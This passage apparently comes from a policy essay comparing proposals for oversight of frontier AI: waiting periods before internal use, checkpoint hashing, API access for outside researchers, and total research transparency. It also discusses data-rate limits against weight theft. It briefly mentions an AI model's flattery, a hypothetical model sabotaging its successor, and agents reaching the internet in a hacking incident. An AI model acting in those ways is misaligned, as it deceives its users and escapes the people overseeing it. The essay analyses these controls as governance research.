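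Patel thinks that before releasing a new model, companies should take the time to make it honest and helpful, and to build filters, monitors and other safeguards against bioweapons and cyberattacks. This makes the proposal less reckless than its title, which calls for Anthropic and OpenAI to release their secret models. It also means that the rule could stop progress altogether. Some employees think the newest models can never be safely released. If they are right, their company could never use those models to help build successors and would have to rely on older ones.

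He also suggests that public versions might refuse to do frontier AI research. Otherwise a foreign developer could use an American model to improve its own while the American company was still waiting. A domestic rival might do the same, because Patel's rule restricts only the use of a model to build its own successor. Read literally, the rule would let OpenAI use a new Claude model to improve GPT on the day of release.

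But refusals weaken the test, because the public would never see the model doing the work that the 90 days are meant to clear it for. OpenAI's replays of its employees' sessions had already shown that some faults may appear only when agents work on a company's own systems. Refusals could also block safety researchers, as the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 did. And the public version may have different safeguards from the internal one. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research as long as its public counterpart, Fable, was available.

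AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, agrees that a company should take the lower-stakes risk first but doubts that a period of public use without incident shows that a model is safe for AI research. This doubt follows from Patel's own premise that public release raises only some of the problems, since solving those leaves the others unsolved. Ninety days would have been more than enough for users to notice GPT-4o's flattery, but a model that behaves well in public could still sabotage its successor.

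The case for taking the smaller risk first also depends on public release being the smaller risk. That is plausible when the main worry is losing control of a much stronger successor, but less so when the released model could help someone start a pandemic, because the harm could be enormous even if no successor were ever built.

### How to check a waiting period

Anyone can see when a company releases a model, so the public half of Patel's rule is easy to check. It is much harder to know what the company's researchers do with the model before its release.

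annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes a mechanism that could help. While training a model, developers save copies of it called checkpoints. For each checkpoint it wanted to use, the developer would send an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights. It could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to as many as 90, partly because some problems, such as those involving large groups of agents, take longer to find.

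The rule would cover a family of models as soon as one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly said a family wasn't covered would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint to deal with a particular incident, such as a model already causing damage, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

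The proposal would let developers keep training a checkpoint during the wait. annawang considered blocking this training too, but worried that developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing and that better algorithms would accumulate and produce a larger jump later.

A hash proves that the model a company uses on day 90 is the one it filed on day 0, but not that nobody used the model on day 30. To check that, an auditor would need records of what the company's chips were running, or an embedded evaluator who could see them. Even then, someone would have to decide what counts as help. A new model that writes training data for its successor is clearly helping, but it's less clear whether one that answers an engineer's question about a bug in the training code is.

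### Kokotajlo's package

Kokotajlo's proposals in his AI Futures Project essay would make it hard for a company to keep using powerful models without many outsiders knowing about them, but they don't require the company to wait. He wanted chief executives to start by declaring that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and promising not to do it. Companies would then make more specific commitments, which governments would back with regulations or executive orders.

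The reporting duty would begin when a company's models reached certain scores on agreed tests. The company would then publish a leaderboard of the best results its internal models had achieved on every important measure. This goes further than California's law, which doesn't require a public report on a model until its release.

The company would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers API access to every model it was still using internally. The researchers could look for faults and study alignment while the company closely monitored their use. The company would publish a safety case explaining why it didn't think it was endangering the public, keep the case up to date, and invite comments. Its employees could criticise the safety case on social media without asking permission.

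Kokotajlo estimated that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the study of these systems. He expected the same small group of executives and officials to keep making the decisions. But they would hear from a wider range of people, and it would be harder for them to use the AI to take power if everyone else knew what it could do.

The parts of the package help to check one another. A company could exaggerate its models' safety or understate their scores, but 10,000 researchers with access could repeat the tests. The researchers couldn't discover a model that the company had left off the list, but employees could, which is a good reason to let employees speak without approval. Kokotajlo aimed to make secret development impossible without breaking a commitment, so someone still has to notice and punish any breach.

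API access provides limited warning because it shows how a model behaves for outside researchers, but not what the company's own agents have been doing. Kokotajlo's researchers would probably also need permission to fine-tune the models, since some hidden abilities are hard to find without it.

He also gave no deadline for granting access. A company could, for example, use a model for six months first, and researchers might then find a fault only after the model had helped build its successor. Combining his package with a waiting period would fix this, because researchers could examine the model while it was still barred from AI research.

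The main risk is misuse. Suppose each of the 10,000 researchers had only a one in 1,000 chance of abusing their access or having their login stolen. The chance of no abuse or theft at all would be 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%, so a company would have to assume that at least one hostile person was using the model. Monitoring would let the company cut that person off, and they couldn't keep the model because they wouldn't have its weights. The risk is smaller than with public release, since the company would know who its users were.

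Kokotajlo argues that foreign governments would learn most of this by spying anyway. That argument applies better to the leaderboard and safety case than to the API. A spy may already know that an American company has a model that can hack well-protected networks, but being able to use the model is more valuable than knowing about it.

### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project's later plan goes much further. Its AI 2040 project describes several possible responses to superintelligence. One of them, Plan A, is an agreement between the United States and China to regulate frontier AI together. Each country would need to check that the other was keeping to the agreement. For this, the plan recommends "total research transparency", which would let rival states, competing companies and the public see nearly all frontier AI research as it happened.

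The two governments would first sign the agreement and require companies to comply. The duty would apply to frontier research in general, so nobody would have to decide whether a particular model was dangerous enough to report. Companies would still own their data centres, but any centre that trained models or ran experiments would sit on a campus with auditors and monitoring devices from both countries. Separate data centres would run approved models for customers, so people could keep using chatbots and other AI services.

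Information inside the research centres would fall into three groups.

| Information | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Model weights, activations, some training data and some training settings | Nobody directly, not even the company's researchers |
| Code, prompts, AI systems' written reasoning and most other records | People working inside the centre, and anyone outside who asked for a particular item |
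| Everything that had entered or left the centre | Everyone |

Members of the public could also buy computing time inside the centres and run experiments on unfinished models, with the same access as a company's researchers. They could work with a model's weights but not copy them.

To make models harder to steal, the centres would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, auction that capacity to people who wanted information, and publish a copy of everything sent. At that rate, copying a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters stored in one byte each, would take about 32 days even if the thief used the entire connection. The limit would not prevent theft, but auditors would have about a month to notice it. The planners consider AI research the most dangerous use of AI, so models that did it would have to stay inside the centres under special controls.

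A METR employee who had worked on the Frontier Risk Report argued for this degree of openness on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to justify every piece of information it wanted to publish by showing a clear link to misalignment. It could ask the companies about particular dangers, but not basic questions, such as how they trained their models, that might have revealed dangers nobody had thought of. Lawyers and publicity staff reviewed the companies' answers before METR received them. For months only a small group inside METR could discuss the material, and when outside experts saw it, they raised many new points.

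With total transparency, outsiders wouldn't need to know in advance what to ask for. They could also check whether companies were following a rule. Researchers at competing companies would be especially useful, since they have the expertise and a good reason to expose a rival that cheats.

The AI Futures Project also expects openness to make companies race less, because a company gains little from inventing a better algorithm if everyone sees it immediately. It gives the example of models that reason in a form people can't read. Many researchers would prefer to avoid such models, but each company has a reason to investigate them in case a competitor does so first. If all the companies could see that nobody was trying to build these models, they could safely avoid them.

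### Espionage, proliferation and politics

Bostrom feared that sharing code would leave the leader too little time to pause. The AI Futures Project answers that governments would set the pace under Plan A, so nobody would need a lead to slow down. This would work only while the agreement lasted. If one country withdrew, both would have almost the same algorithms, and the race models suggest that closely matched rivals take the greatest risks. Total transparency could therefore increase the danger if the agreement failed, even if it would make a successful agreement safer.

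Openness would also help secret projects outside the agreement. The planners guess, very roughly, that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, and that 47% would still leak if auditors published only edited reports, because researchers would remember ideas and take them home. Keeping researchers inside the centres and cutting off nearly all communication would reduce this to 14%, by their estimate, but outsiders could then check very little. The planners accept the extra leaks because they think bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects.

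Attackers could also find dangerous details in the published records. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the methods behind their cryptography findings, but under total transparency anyone who asked could normally see a model's written reasoning about such a weakness. Plan A allows a small amount of other sensitive information to stay private, but someone would have to recognise it as sensitive before the first request arrived. The exception would also give companies and governments a way to hide embarrassing material.

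Publication might also discourage some safety research. The planners worry that companies would avoid experiments that could make their models look bad, because they couldn't keep the results private.

The political obstacles are probably the largest. Planned Obsolescence concedes that the plan would practically wipe out the companies' extremely valuable intellectual property and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The Trump administration has refused to show the public a seven-page framework for testing AI, so it seems unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into American laboratories soon. Amodei supports international coordination on safety but also wants to maintain export controls and prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

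There has been some progress. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Each side would still choose what to report, but a government that won't report accidents to a rival won't share its research either. METR's work on outside auditing is meant partly as a prototype for a more limited system, in case total transparency proves impossible.

### How the proposals compare

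| | Patel's amendment | Kokotajlo's package | Total research transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning gained | 90 days of public use before a model helps build its successor | Possibly earlier, but with no deadline for researchers' access | Earliest, because outsiders could follow training as it happens |
| Misuse risk | Highest if safeguards fail, because anyone can sign up | Lower, because the company knows and monitors its users | Weights stay protected, but algorithms and dangerous findings may spread |
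| Effect on racing | Slows companies that obey; may help those the rule doesn't cover | Sets no speed limit and may spur rivals | Reduces the reward for racing while the agreement lasts; could produce a close race if it fails |
| Enforceability | Release is easy to check, internal use is hard | Outsiders can check scores but not find hidden models | Strong inside monitored data centres, but needs a treaty and a way to find secret ones |

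The Hugging Face attack is a useful test case because it involved a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Patel's amendment would not have prevented it, because the model was taking a hacking test, which his rule allows, and wasn't building a successor.

Kokotajlo's package might have helped a little. If his researchers had had access to the model, they could have discovered how well it could hack, and a published score might have led companies like Hugging Face to strengthen their defences. But the researchers wouldn't have seen the records from late May of OpenAI's agents reaching the internet.

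Under total transparency, anyone could have requested those records or used an AI to search them for signs of escape. OpenAI's leaders would have been less likely to miss a warning that outsiders were discussing in public. But criminals could also have searched the records to learn how the agents got out.
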